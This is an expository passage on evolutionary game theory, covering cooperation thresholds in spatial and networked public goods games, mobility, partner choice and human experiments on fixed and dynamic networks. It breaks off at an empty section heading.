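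These hidden links change the effect of noise. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, compared groups of two with groups of five on the square lattice. With groups of two, cooperators did best at an intermediate noise level, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and the threshold rose to the well-mixed value of r = 2 at both very low and very high noise. With groups of five, the threshold was lowest without noise and rose steadily with noise. Measured as r/G, it was below the threshold for pairs at every noise level, but full cooperation required a slightly higher r/G in groups of five than in pairs.

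In the two-player game, only lattices with overlapping triangles behave in this way. Szolnoki and colleagues argue that a shared group creates triangles in effect, because a player, its neighbour and a diagonal player all influence one another's income. They tested the idea on other networks:

- On the honeycomb lattice, which has no triangles, moving from pairs to groups of four removed the best intermediate noise level.
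- On random networks in which everyone has four neighbours, moving from pairs to groups of five had the same effect.
- On the triangular lattice, which already has overlapping triangles, moving from pairs to groups of seven shifted the thresholds but left the shape of the curve alone.

Perc and colleagues conclude that the differences between lattices disappear in group games. This is true of the response to noise, but the thresholds still differ between lattices.

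Flores and colleagues studied a game in which each player counts only its income from the group centred on itself. Income then depends only on direct neighbours again, which removes the hidden links, and the contrast between square and Kagome lattices returns. When they also redrew every player's partners at random at each step, cooperators did well only if r was above G.

### An equation for the one-group game

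Almost all thresholds in group games come from simulation, but Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, derived some mathematically for the one-group game on random networks where every player has k neighbours. Their equations track the share of players with each combination of strategy and number of cooperating neighbours, which gives ten categories when k = 4. This is more detailed than pair approximation but still ignores loops in the network.

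Without noise, a player copies a neighbour only if the neighbour earns more. A cooperator with m′ cooperating neighbours earns r(m′ + 1)/5 − 1, and a defector with m of them earns rm/5, so the cooperator is ahead if

m′ + 1 − m > 5/r.

The left side is a whole number, so the outcome changes only at certain values of r. If r is between 2.5 and 5, a cooperator beats a neighbouring defector whenever it has more cooperating neighbours than the defector does. If r is between 5/3 and 2.5, it needs at least two more. Below 5/3 it needs at least three more, which is impossible because it has at most three cooperating neighbours and the defector has at least one. Cooperators therefore die out below 5/3 at any noise level.

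Cooperators survive from r = 2.5 upwards when there is no noise, both in the equations and in simulations with 100,000 players. The threshold approaches 5 as the noise grows. Takiguchi and Nemoto prove that the threshold equals k + 1 in the limit of very large noise, the same as in a well-mixed population, and that the two strategies no longer coexist.

When r is above 5 and there is no noise, gangs of one or two defectors wander across the network and merge when they meet, much as in Szabó and Tőke's two-player simulations. Unlike in those simulations, the gangs cannot die out by chance, so the number of defectors falls only through merging, roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, until one gang is left.

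The threshold of 2.5 does not hold on the square lattice, where Flores and colleagues found that cooperators died out at almost zero noise whenever r was below 5. The difference may come from the loops that the equations ignore, or from the rare errors that remain at any noise above zero. Takiguchi and Nemoto's simulations at low noise also showed a sharp boundary near r = 4 that the equations did not reproduce.

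### The threshold under weak selection

In the full game, where each player collects payoffs from all k + 1 groups, exact thresholds can be derived under weak selection. The argument is similar to the one behind b/c > k. Under death-birth replacement, a cooperator competes with players two steps away, and on average it has one more cooperating neighbour than they do. If the network has no triangles, the cooperator and its competitors benefit equally, on average, from cooperators further away.

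With k = 4, a cooperator's own contributions return r, and the extra neighbour, who shares two groups with it, adds 2r/5. The total of 7r/5 exceeds the cost of 5 if r is above 25/7, or 3.57. For other numbers of neighbours the condition is

r > (k + 1)²/(k + 3).

Triangles lower the threshold because they also give a cooperator an advantage among players two steps away. If C is the clustering coefficient, the denominator of the threshold becomes k + 3 + (k − 1)C. Triangles do not lower the threshold in the donation game, where a player receives help only from its direct neighbours. Wang and colleagues point out that pair approximation misses the term with C.

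| Large lattice | Group size | Death-birth | Imitation | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, k = 4 | 5 | 3.57 | 3.95 | 5 |
| Kagome, k = 4 | 5 | 3.13 | 3.57 | 5 |
| Triangular, k = 6 | 7 | 4.45 | 4.90 | 7 |

Under pairwise comparison, the cooperator and its rival are neighbours and receive equal help from others, so the lattice supports cooperation no better than a well-mixed population. This agrees with Takiguchi and Nemoto's result for large noise. In simulations with the same copying rule, cooperators survive from r = 3.74 because K = 0.5 is far from weak selection. That value is close to the death-birth threshold of 3.57 only by coincidence, because the update rules and measures of success differ. The thresholds are higher in a small population. With 100 players on the square lattice, the death-birth threshold rises to 3.77.

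### Larger groups

In the prisoner's dilemma, giving each player more neighbours eventually destroys cooperation. Szolnoki and Perc (2011), in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, found that larger groups instead helped cooperators in the public goods game. They simulated lattices of up to 1,600 players a side, with groups of 5 to 445, and measured the lowest r/G at which cooperators survived. This threshold is always 1 in a well-mixed population, but on the lattice it fell as groups grew, with no sign of a return to 1 even in the largest groups.

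A straight border again shows the reason. If groups are square blocks of s × s players, so that G = s², a cooperator at the border earns more than the defector facing it when r is above s. This threshold is 3 for 3 × 3 groups and 5 for 5 × 5 groups, compared with 9 and 25 in a well-mixed population. Being one column closer to the cooperators' side gives a player s more contributors in each group, and this number grows with group size while the cost per group stays at 1.

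Larger groups still need a larger r. At r/G = 0.24, a pool for 301 players multiplies contributions by about 72. Large groups therefore make cooperation easier when each contribution is worth the same to every member regardless of group size, as with a clean park, because r/G is then the right measure. They do not make it easier when the pool multiplies money by a fixed factor and divides it among the members, because r is then the right measure.

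Szolnoki and Perc also varied whom a player could copy. The threshold for cooperation was lowest when players copied only their four nearest neighbours, higher when they copied anyone in the group centred on themselves, and highest when they copied anyone in any of their groups. So it helps cooperators to earn from people they cannot copy. Szolnoki and Perc report that Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco had found the opposite in two-player games, where cooperation declined as the networks for playing and for copying overlapped less.

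When players counted payoffs only from the group centred on themselves but copied anyone in any of their groups, cooperation did best at an intermediate group size G. Here too, the result did not return to that of a well-mixed population.

In large groups, defectors can also win after nearly dying out. In groups of five, when r is too low, the share of cooperators falls to zero. In groups of 445 with r/G = 0.6 and the widest copying range, cooperators first took over most of the defectors' territory. The few remaining defectors were then surrounded by cooperators and drew on nearly the same pools as their neighbors without contributing. Defection spread, partly to players far away, and cooperators died out. If the simulation had been stopped early, cooperators would have appeared to win.

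Szolnoki and Perc connect their findings to experiments by Isaac, Walker and Williams, in which groups of 40 or 100 people provided public goods more efficiently than groups of 4 or 10. The connection is loose because the model's results come from copying and from borders on a lattice, and the similar results in the experiments could have a different cause.

### Pools that need a minimum number of contributors

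Some public goods, such as a bridge, are worthless until enough people contribute. Perc and colleagues describe simulations of this case with groups of 25 on a square lattice at r/G = 0.6. If a group had fewer than a critical number M of contributors, their contributions were wasted.

With M = 2, almost every cooperator belonged to groups that reached the minimum. Having more cooperators nearby helped them little, so clustering gave them no particular advantage, and a moderate share of cooperators lived among a majority of defectors. With M = 17, isolated cooperators contributed, got nothing back and soon died out. Where cooperators were by chance dense enough at the start, their groups reached the minimum and earned returns, and these areas spread until cooperators nearly took over. A high threshold can thus produce more cooperation than a low one, because it rewards only clusters. At very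 low r, however, a small M worked best.

Players may also make their contributions depend on others. In *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games*, a conditional cooperator contributes to a group only if it contains at least a given number of other cooperators. The strictest type, in groups of five, requires all four others to be cooperators. When this type shared the lattice equally with defectors and unconditional cooperators, defectors died out even as r approached 1. Conditional cooperators next to defectors stop contributing to the groups they share with them, so each cluster of defectors is surrounded by players who give it nothing, and it shrinks. According to Perc and colleagues, these strategies have no such effect in a population without structure. Conditional strategies also require players to know their partners' strategies, which plain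 network reciprocity does not.

### Paying per game or paying once

On a network with uneven degrees, players belong to different numbers of groups, and the groups differ in size. In 2008 Francisco Santos, Marta Santos and Jorge Pacheco extended the public goods game to such networks. A player with k neighbours takes part in k + 1 games, and they considered two ways of paying:

- Under a fixed cost per game, a cooperator pays 1 into each of its k + 1 pools, so hubs pay far more in total than leaves.
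- Under a fixed cost per person, a cooperator has 1 to give and divides it equally, so each pool gets 1/(k + 1).

The two versions differ only in scale on a lattice, because everybody has the same k, but they differ greatly on scale-free networks. Perc and colleagues report that with a cost per person, cooperation was viable on scale-free networks from r/(average degree + 1) = 0.3, or r = 1.5 for an average degree of 4. This is less than half the value needed on lattices. Cooperators also took over the whole scale-free network at values of r where they could not survive on a regular one. The gain was much smaller with a cost per game. Halliday (2008) notes in *Diversity and Cooperation*, a blog post about the paper, that cooperation in this case began to increase at a similar point on both kinds of network.

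In the lecture *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action*, Pacheco (2009) used star networks to show how a hub can earn more than its leaves. In a star with ten leaves, each leaf belongs to two groups, a pair consisting of itself and the hub, and the hub's group of eleven. The hub belongs to all eleven groups. If the hub is the only cooperator, it earns more than each leaf when r is above 22/9, or about 2.44, whether it pays the full cost in every group or splits that cost among its groups. Splitting divides both the hub's expense and the benefits it produces by eleven, so the threshold is the same.

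The two rules separate as soon as some leaves also cooperate:

| Cooperating leaves, out of ten | r at which the hub beats a defecting leaf, cost per game | The same, cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| 1 | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.57 | 0.60 |

On a star with ten leaves and a cost per person, each cooperator splits a total contribution of 1 equally among its games. A cooperating leaf therefore puts 1/2 into the pair it forms with the hub, while the hub puts in only 1/11 and collects from many such pairs. At r = 1.5, a cooperating hub with two cooperating leaves earns 0.58 and a defecting leaf earns 0.22, so defecting leaves copy the hub and cooperation spreads. With a cost per game, the hub pays 1 in each of its 11 games, earns −1.59 and is likely to copy a defecting leaf, which earns 1.16.

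Defecting hubs also earn well until their neighbors copy them, which weakens the hubs just as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. In Pacheco's simulations, the most connected players quickly became cooperators.

One threshold in the last row of the table is below 1, where every pool shrinks and contributing makes the whole population poorer. Cooperation can spread there anyway, because players on the leaves see only that the hub is doing well. McAvoy and colleagues found that producing goods with a fixed cost can also spread under weak selection while making the population poorer. They also proved that the division of costs affects only the size of the critical benefit-to-cost ratio. Whether a network can favour producers at all depends on how the benefits are distributed. In a rich club with six central players and a large periphery, for example, death-birth replacement can favour producers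 who divide one fixed benefit among their neighbours, but not producers who give every neighbour a full benefit, however the costs are divided.

The 2008 result still assumes that players add up their payoffs from all their games. It also counts a hub and a leaf as equal cooperators, though the hub gives each of its 51 pools about a fiftieth of a unit and the leaf gives each of its two pools half a unit. Halliday objects that where people expect contributions in proportion to means, they might regard a rich person's small gift as a form of defection. Santos, Santos and Pacheco had already written, in a passage Halliday quotes, that their results may apply best to communities in which the act of giving matters more than the amount given. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* uses the same premise to split costs in the two-player game.

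*Networks beyond pairwise interactions* suggests that a cost per person suits a limited resource, such as time or money, that people must divide among their commitments. A cost per game suits expenses that add up with each commitment, as taxes may.

### Who gets rich

Even when everybody cooperates, the network determines how players share the gains. In the passage Halliday quotes, the 2008 paper reports that wealth was evenly spread on regular networks, whether players paid a cost per person or per game. On scale-free networks, wealth followed a power law, with a few very rich players. A cost per person led to fewer poor players and more rich ones than a cost per game.

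The star shows that the leaves around a hub can still do badly. Suppose all eleven players cooperate and r = 1.5:

| | Cost per game | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Hub earns | 5.5 | 4.13 |
| Each leaf earns | 1 | 0.14 |
| Hub's share of total wealth | 35% | 75% |

If everyone contributes and the cost is per game, a player earns r − 1 from each group they belong to, so wealth is proportional to the number of groups. If the cost is per person, leaves lose money whenever r is below 1.32, even when everyone contributes. Yet cooperation spreads from r = 1.10 if the hub and two leaves start as cooperators. Between r = 1.10 and r = 1.32, cooperation therefore takes over, but the ten leaves end up worse off than if nobody had contributed.

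Researchers have also changed the rules to favour or burden the hubs. According to Perc and colleagues, cooperation declines if well-connected cooperators contribute more than others, and it increases if players with few links contribute the most or if hubs receive a larger share of each pool. The policies that most increase cooperation therefore also widen the gap between hubs and everyone else. In *Heterogeneous resource allocation can change social hierarchy in public goods games*, Meloni, Xia and Moreno (2017) let players shift their contributions towards the games that had paid well before. Wealth then followed Pareto's law, the power law that economists observe among the rich. The standard game does not reproduce this distribution.

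The pattern of links matters as well as the number. Perc and colleagues summarise simulations by Rong and colleagues in which cooperation began at lower r when hubs were linked mostly to players with few neighbours, and was hindered when hubs were linked mostly to one another. Rong's group also found that clustering favoured cooperation in group games on uneven networks because it helped compact groups of cooperators form and last.

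### Networks whose links join whole groups

An ordinary network does not record which groups exist. If three scientists are all linked as co-authors, they may have written one paper together or three papers in pairs. The games above therefore assume that each player and its neighbours form a group, which puts all of a hub's contacts into one pool even if they are not linked to each other. A hypergraph records the groups directly. Each of its links, called hyperlinks or hyperedges, can join any number of players, and a player takes part in one game for each hyperlink it belongs to.

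Weak selection gives a simple threshold for the most regular case. Suppose every player belongs to d groups of size g, any two players share at most one group, and players under death-birth replacement compete to replace members of their own groups. In a large population a cooperator again has one extra cooperating partner compared with its rival, and here the two share one group. The cooperator pays d and gets back dr/g from its own contributions and r/g from the extra partner, so selection favours cooperation if

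r > g × d/(d + 1).

For groups of five, the threshold is 3.33 if each player belongs to two groups, 4.17 for five groups, and 4.76 for twenty. On the square lattice, where each player also belongs to five groups of five, it is 3.57. The threshold is lower on the lattice because neighbours there share two groups, so more of a cooperator's benefit comes from the partners most likely to cooperate.

As players join more groups, the threshold approaches g, the well-mixed value. *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* describes the same tendency in simulations by Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues (*Evolutionary dynamics of higher-order interactions in social networks*, 2020). In these simulations, which used groups of two to five players, denser group links brought the outcome closer to that of a well-mixed population.

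If groups differ in size, the small ones make cooperation easier. A well-mixed player who contributes 1 to a pair and 1 to a group of five gets back r/2 + r/5 from those contributions, so contributing is worthwhile when r is above 2.86. In the group of five alone, r would have to be above 5. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues also assumed that real collaborations in science and technology have the group sizes that suit the underlying game best, and inferred from the data how the benefit must depend on group size. The inferred benefits and costs differed between fields. The assumption may be wrong, since collaborations may have the sizes they do for reasons unrelated to the game.

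In the formula above, group size drops out if r is measured relative to g. But for uneven populations, Burgio, Matamalas and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of Cooperation in the Presence of Higher-Order Interactions*, expect structure to give cooperators a larger advantage in larger groups. They base this on an analysis of when a rare strategy can invade.

Later work extended the exact theory beyond regular cases. *Evolutionary game on any hypergraph* (2024) gives conditions for cooperation on every hypergraph when a cooperator bears a fixed cost for each group it belongs to. It adapts death-birth replacement, imitation and pairwise comparison to groups, and adds two rules, one in which players compare payoffs within a group and one in which they compare them between groups. *Evolutionary game dynamics for higher-order interactions* (2025) calculates fixation thresholds for populations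 that interact both in pairs and in larger groups.

Both of these concern pools that grow in proportion to the contributions. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) drops that assumption and lets players belong to groups of two different sizes at once. Even in a well-mixed population, combining two group sizes produced a wider range of long-run outcomes than using a single size. The paper also measured how far the dynamics on hypergraphs depart from the well-mixed case, which researchers have studied much more thoroughly for other processes than for evolutionary games.

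## When players move or change partners

In most of the models so far, players keep the same neighbours for the whole simulation. Real neighbourhoods are rarely so stable, because animals wander and people lose touch. Some players move or swap partners regardless of how those partners behaved. This kind of change tends to weaken network reciprocity, although a little of it can help. Players may also leave defectors on purpose and look for cooperators. This partner choice is a second mechanism that can sustain cooperation where fixed neighbours cannot.

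### Random movement on a lattice

Network reciprocity depends on cooperators having more cooperative partners than defectors do. Movement reduces this difference, because a player that moves leaves behind neighbours that behave as it does. If everybody moved far and often, the population would be well mixed and cooperators would die out.

In *Does mobility decrease cooperation?*, Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon studied slower movement. Their players fill only part of a 100 × 100 square lattice. They play the weak prisoner's dilemma at T = 1.4 with up to four neighbours, and then all simultaneously copy the most successful player nearby. Finally, each player picks one of the four adjacent sites at random and, if it is empty, moves there with probability m.

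When players filled 70% of the sites and nobody moved, about 20% of them cooperated. Cooperators died out if the mobility m was above about 0.33. But with m = 0.1 they did better than without movement over a broad range of densities, and best when players filled about 75% of the sites. This is probably because empty sites protect clusters of cooperators from defectors but also stop the clusters from growing, and slow movement shifts the gaps without breaking up the clusters too quickly.

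On a sparsely filled lattice, any movement destroyed cooperation. Isolated groups of cooperators can survive there if nobody moves, but a moving defector eventually reaches each group. On a crowded lattice, cooperators survived even at m = 1, because players seldom had an empty site to move into.

The results change if players move after playing but before copying. Suppose a cooperator earns 2 from two cooperating neighbours and then moves next to a defector that has met only other defectors and earned nothing. The defector copies the cooperator before the two have played each other. Similarly, a defector that moves from a group of defectors to the edge of a cooperating cluster becomes a cooperator before it can exploit anyone. With this order, cooperators took over the population at intermediate densities, and two cooperators among defectors were sometimes enough to start the takeover. Which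 order is more realistic depends on whether organisms disperse before or after they reproduce.

Sicardi, Fort and colleagues (2008), in *Random mobility and spatial structure often enhance cooperation*, extended the model to games in which a cooperator's payoff against a defector, S, is not zero. When players copied before moving, the results at T = 1.4 were the same for every S between −0.2 and 0.13. The lower limit is −0.2 because a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour earns 3 + S, and only above that value is this more than the 2.8 earned by a defector with two cooperating neighbours. Below −0.2, movement eliminated cooperators at every density. When players moved before copying, nearly everyone cooperated at a density of 0.5 even with S = −2.5.

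In the snowdrift game, a full lattice often reduces cooperation. But when players could move, they cooperated more than a well-mixed population would have, unless the lattice was crowded.

All these simulations use copy-the-best, the rule that most helps cooperators on a fixed lattice. *Spatial social dilemmas* (Vainstein and Arenzon, 2015), a more systematic study, again found that intermediate density and mobility can increase cooperation, but it also used simultaneous copying without noise. The evidence that slow movement helps cooperation is therefore much weaker for players who copy with some randomness.

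### Partners who change at random

In public goods games, players can change groups without moving. In *Cooperation in public goods game on square lattices with agents changing interaction groups* (Miszczak, 2025), each player has its own group of partners, and some players are "roaming". After each round, a roaming player has a 1/2 probability of replacing its group with a new random one, regardless of what its partners did. Players copy strategies according to the Fermi formula with K = 0.5.

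When players drew partners only from their four or eight nearest neighbours, roaming made little difference, though with eight neighbours, having 40% of players roam made cooperation harder. Roaming helped more clearly when players drew partners from the whole population. Cooperation then spread at a lower multiplication factor r if 10% of players roamed than if nobody did, but having 40% roam was worse than having none. The best share of roaming players rose with the maximum group size and hardly depended on population size.

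So the clearest gain came from a version in which the lattice no longer limits who plays with whom. Each run lasted only about 2,000 steps, which may be too short to reveal slow declines. The harm from too much roaming fits the earlier finding by Flores and colleagues that cooperators need r above the group size when everyone's partners change at every step.

Ties between people also come and go for reasons unrelated to cooperation, such as timetables. *Evolution of cooperation on temporal networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) used records of face-to-face contact at a conference, in an office and among high-school students in two different years. The researchers divided each record into periods of between one hour and a day and built a separate network for each period. Simulated players played the weak prisoner's dilemma for a number of rounds on one network before switching to the next.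 For comparison, the researchers also ran the game on a single fixed network of every contact in the record.

Cooperators generally did better on the changing networks at almost every T. The exception was when the network changed nearly as fast as strategies did, because clusters of cooperators had no time to form. Part of the advantage probably comes from having fewer partners at a time, since the fixed network combines contacts that never happened in the same period. In simulations on artificial networks, the advantage shrank as more of the ties were active at once.

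Real contacts come in bursts separated by long silences. When Li and colleagues shuffled the records to remove the bursts, cooperation rose. They also measured how much the network changed from one period to the next, as the fraction of ties present in either period that were present in only one. Cooperation was highest when this fraction was intermediate.

In contrast, *Network Fluctuations Hinder Cooperation in Evolutionary Games* reports that random rewiring of links hindered cooperation in simulations that started with Barabási–Albert scale-free networks. This result is compatible with Li and colleagues' if cooperation on a scale-free network depends on hubs keeping their cooperating neighbours. Random rewiring replaces those neighbours, whereas the networks in Li and colleagues' simulations repeat the same sequence of contacts.

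Exact theory under weak selection supports the idea that changing partners can help cooperation. *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* (2023) proves that switching between networks can favour cooperation even if each network would inhibit it when fixed. Meng, McAvoy and Li (2025), in *Promoting collective cooperation through temporal interactions*, derived a condition for arbitrary sequences of interactions and found that cooperation does best when hubs take part in the later interactions.

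### Dropping defectors

Fixed networks support cooperation mainly when players have few ties, but many real networks are dense. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, cite an average of 30 ties for film actors and 15 for biologists who write papers together. Under the b/c > k rule, cooperation among film actors would require a benefit more than 30 times the cost.

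They therefore let players change their ties as well as their strategies. Their simulations had 1,000 players, half of them cooperators, who at first all had the same number of ties. At each step, one of two things happens. In a strategy update, a player compares its total payoff with a neighbour's and may copy it by the Fermi formula. In a tie update, two linked players reconsider their link:

- If both cooperate, they keep it.
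- If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator wants to leave. It succeeds with a probability that rises with its payoff relative to the defector's, again by the Fermi formula, and then links to a random neighbour of the defector.
- If both defect, both want to leave. The same formula decides which of them keeps the tie and redirects it to one of the other's neighbours.

Linking to a partner's partner requires only local information. It is also reasonable when the partner is a defector, because defectors look for cooperators too, so their neighbours may well be cooperators.

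The ratio W is the number of tie updates per strategy update. At W = 0 the network is fixed, and with 30 ties per player the results matched those of a well-mixed population. With b/c = 2, cooperators eliminated defectors once W was above about 4. Because 1,000 players with 30 ties each share 15,000 ties, at W = 4 each tie is reviewed only about once for every four times a player considers copying someone. Santos and colleagues tested 10 to 40 ties per player and found that the critical ratio rose with the number of ties, because there were more to review.

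Stronger selection also raised the critical ratio. If b = 2 and c = 1, a cooperator with 30 ties, half of them to cooperators, earns 0, while a defector with the same ties earns 30. Under the weak selection used in the main simulations (K = 200), the cooperator still has a 0.46 probability of getting away from the defector. If K were 10, the probability would be only 0.05, and the cooperator would need many more attempts.

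Some of the benefit comes from hubs. Near the critical ratio, the few surviving cooperators attract so many ties that they become hubs, and their payoffs grow because the model adds up what they earn from each tie. Hubs can also form without anyone leaving a defector. In *Making new connections towards cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game* (Szolnoki, Perc and Danku, 2008), players start on a square lattice and gain a tie whenever somebody copies them. Cooperators reached 66% at T = 1.24, whereas on the unchanged lattice they died out at T = 1.115. Cooperation did best when the network stopped growing once one player had 50 to 70 ties. Without a limit, the population approached the well-mixed case.

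*Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Dynamical Networks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2010) comes closer to isolating partner choice. In its model, ties change much faster than strategies, and each tie breaks with a probability that depends on the two players' strategies. When a tie breaks, one of the two players, picked at random, gets a new partner from anywhere in the population, and the other loses a tie. Players whose ties break more often therefore end up with fewer ties.

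If ties between a cooperator and a defector break twice as often as ties between two cooperators, a lone defector among cooperators has half as many partners as they do. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the defector earns 3 from each partner and a cooperator earns 2, but the cooperator's total is higher because it has twice as many partners, so defection cannot spread. In general, cooperators resist defectors if the ratio of the two breaking probabilities is above T/R, which is 1.5 here.

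A lone cooperator among defectors still does worse than the defectors, so the outcome depends on the starting share of cooperators. In the example, cooperators take over if they start as more than half of the population. If their ties to defectors break four times as often as their ties to one another, a starting share of one sixth is enough.

Fixed neighbourhoods contribute nothing to this result, because new partners come from the whole population and ties turn over before anyone copies a strategy. Cooperators win because defectors lose partners, not because strategies spread between neighbours, as in network reciprocity. The model assumes that players add up their payoffs. Defectors still earn more per game, so averaging payoffs instead would remove the cooperators' advantage.

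### Experiments in which people choose partners

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, tested partner choice in groups of about 20 people recruited online. They first linked 20% of all possible pairs at random, giving each person about four neighbours. In each round, participants could pay 50 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 100, or do nothing. They had to treat all neighbours alike, and they saw what each had done in the previous round. After every round, the game continued with probability 0.8, so it lasted five rounds on average.

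In two of the conditions, the researchers then picked some pairs at random. One member of each pair learned what the other had just done and could form a link between them or break an existing one.

| Condition | Pairs picked per round | Chance that a player can drop a given partner | Cooperation over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random new network every round | – | – | Fell |
| Fixed network | 0% | 0% | Fell |
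| Slow change | 10% | 5% | Fell |
| Fast change | 30% | 15% | Stayed high |

Participants tended to break links with defectors and form links with cooperators, but the threat of losing partners does not by itself explain why cooperators earned more. Suppose a participant's neighbour always cooperates but drops defectors at the first opportunity. Cooperating with this neighbour earns 50 points a round for five rounds on average, or 250 in all. Defecting earns 100 points a round until the neighbour leaves or the game ends, or about 312 points with fast change and 417 with slow change. Defection would earn more even with fast change, so cooperators must also have gained from attracting new partners or from avoiding retaliation. New links were much more common than broken ones in the early rounds.

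Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the data in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* and concluded that defectors in the fast condition were fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their neighbours did, perhaps to attract partners. The evidence is mixed, because over the whole game these defectors still switched to cooperating more often when more of their neighbours cooperated.

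*Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* reports an experiment with 1,529 people and the same payoffs, in which cooperation was highest when ties changed at an intermediate rate. When ties changed too slowly, participants kept many partners, including defectors. When ties changed too fast, defectors reconnected with cooperators faster than cooperators could get away, and cooperators responded by defecting.

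A network's initial shape may matter less when people can choose their partners. *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* reports an experiment in which 2,675 people played on clustered or random networks. Initial clustering predicted cooperation when ties were fixed but not when participants could change them.

Moving through space gives people much less control over their partners than cutting ties does. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, had people play a prisoner's dilemma on a partly empty grid and found that being able to move had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, because the cooperators at the edges stopped tolerating defectors. One likely reason mobility helps less than rewiring is that a person who moves away from a defector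 also leaves cooperating neighbours behind, whereas a person who cuts a tie keeps all the others. The lattice models also leave out this kind of breakup, in which cooperators react to how their neighbours have treated them.

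## Experiments with people on fixed networks

People do more than copy their neighbours, so it takes experiments to find out whether a fixed network helps them cooperate. In most experiments, software assigns each participant a few anonymous neighbours, and in each round the participant makes a single choice to cooperate or defect with all of them. Participants then see what each neighbour did and, in many experiments, what each earned. In the control condition, they get new neighbours every round. If network reciprocity works for people, cooperation should last longer with fixed neighbours than with changing ones.

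### Small lattices

For *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues recruited 400 biology students and divided them into 25 groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds on a 4 × 4 lattice with opposite edges joined, so everyone had four neighbours. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each and two defectors €0.10 each. A defector who met a cooperator earned €0.40, and the cooperator got nothing. This is a donation game with b = €0.30 and c = €0.10, plus a fixed €0.10 per game. Fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout, while in the other ten everyone moved to a random position after each round.

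Cooperation started at 70.0% with fixed neighbours and 70.6% with changing ones, then declined in both conditions. The difference between the conditions was not significant in any round after correction for multiple comparisons. Stable clusters of cooperators did not form.

The students changed strategy too often for clusters to last. At the start, 38% of their choices differed from what copy-the-best would have produced. Defectors whose four neighbours all defected switched to cooperation 25% of the time. Cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 28% of the time, although this happened in only 45 situations. Traulsen and colleagues fitted a model in which players either copy the best or choose at random. A random choice agrees with copy-the-best half the time, so in the fitted model, players choose at random in 76% of decisions at first and in about 30% by the last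 round. In simulations with this much randomness, fixed and changing neighbours gave almost the same results.

Helbing and Yu (2010), in *The Future of Social Experimenting*, replied that 25 rounds may be too few. In their simulations, average payoffs fell at first and recovered only after about 40 rounds, as cooperation increased. They recommended at least 60 rounds, or payoffs that would make the recovery come sooner. However, they saw this recovery in simulations where players also played against themselves, which the students did not do.

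### Hundreds of people on one network

Later experiments were longer and much larger. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) placed 169 students on a 13 × 13 lattice with eight neighbours each, as in Nowak and May's model. Cooperators earned 7 cents from each cooperating neighbour, defectors earned 10 cents, and nobody earned anything from a defector. This is a weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.43, low enough for clusters of cooperators to expand under the copy-the-best rule. When the researchers simulated that rule on the same lattice, either almost everyone or nobody ended up cooperating, depending on the starting arrangement.

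The students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with changing neighbours and 58 with fixed neighbours again. Cooperation started above 50%, fell for about 25 rounds and levelled off near 20%, where it stayed while neighbours changed. When the neighbours became fixed again, cooperation restarted at 32%, evidently because some participants hoped to rebuild it with lasting partners, but it soon fell back to about 20%.

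Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the same payoffs with 1,229 students from 42 Spanish high schools. They put 625 of them on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on an uneven network where they had 2 to 16 neighbours. Both groups played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and then 59 with changing ones.

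On both networks, cooperation dropped quickly from about 60% to 40% and then drifted down to about 30%. In a later analysis of the lattice data, the final level was around 35%. Cooperation followed nearly the same path on both networks, although simulations with payoff-based copying had suggested that the uneven network would sustain much more of it. People with more neighbours did not cooperate noticeably more or less than others, but there were too few of them to estimate the difference precisely.

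The experiment did not fully test the hub effect. In simulations, hubs help cooperation mainly when players add up their payoffs, but the students saw their neighbours' payoffs per link, which hid any advantage a hub had from playing more games. The largest hub also had only 16 neighbours.

In both experiments, the same people played with fixed neighbours and then with changing ones, so they had already seen cooperation decline when the control began. This probably explains why cooperation started so low in the control. Traulsen and colleagues used separate groups for the two conditions and still found no effect of fixed neighbours.

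### A public goods game on five networks

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, varied the pattern of links in a public goods game while giving every player five neighbours. Groups of 24 people recruited online played ten rounds. The software multiplied the amount each player chose to contribute and divided it equally among that player and the five neighbours. The five networks ranged from four separate groups of six, with a clustering coefficient of 1, to a random regular network, with a coefficient of 0.09.

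Participants saw only their own five neighbours, so all positions looked alike to them. Suri and Watts found no significant difference in average contributions between the networks, although dense groups should have an advantage if people contribute more when those around them do, since their members can reinforce one another's contributions.

They then added artificial players who always contributed either everything or nothing. People next to full contributors gave more and people next to non-contributors gave less, and the two responses were equally likely. Neighbours could therefore reinforce either high or low contributions, which helps explain why clustering made no difference on average. Full contributors increased giving only among their direct neighbours.

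### Moody conditional cooperators

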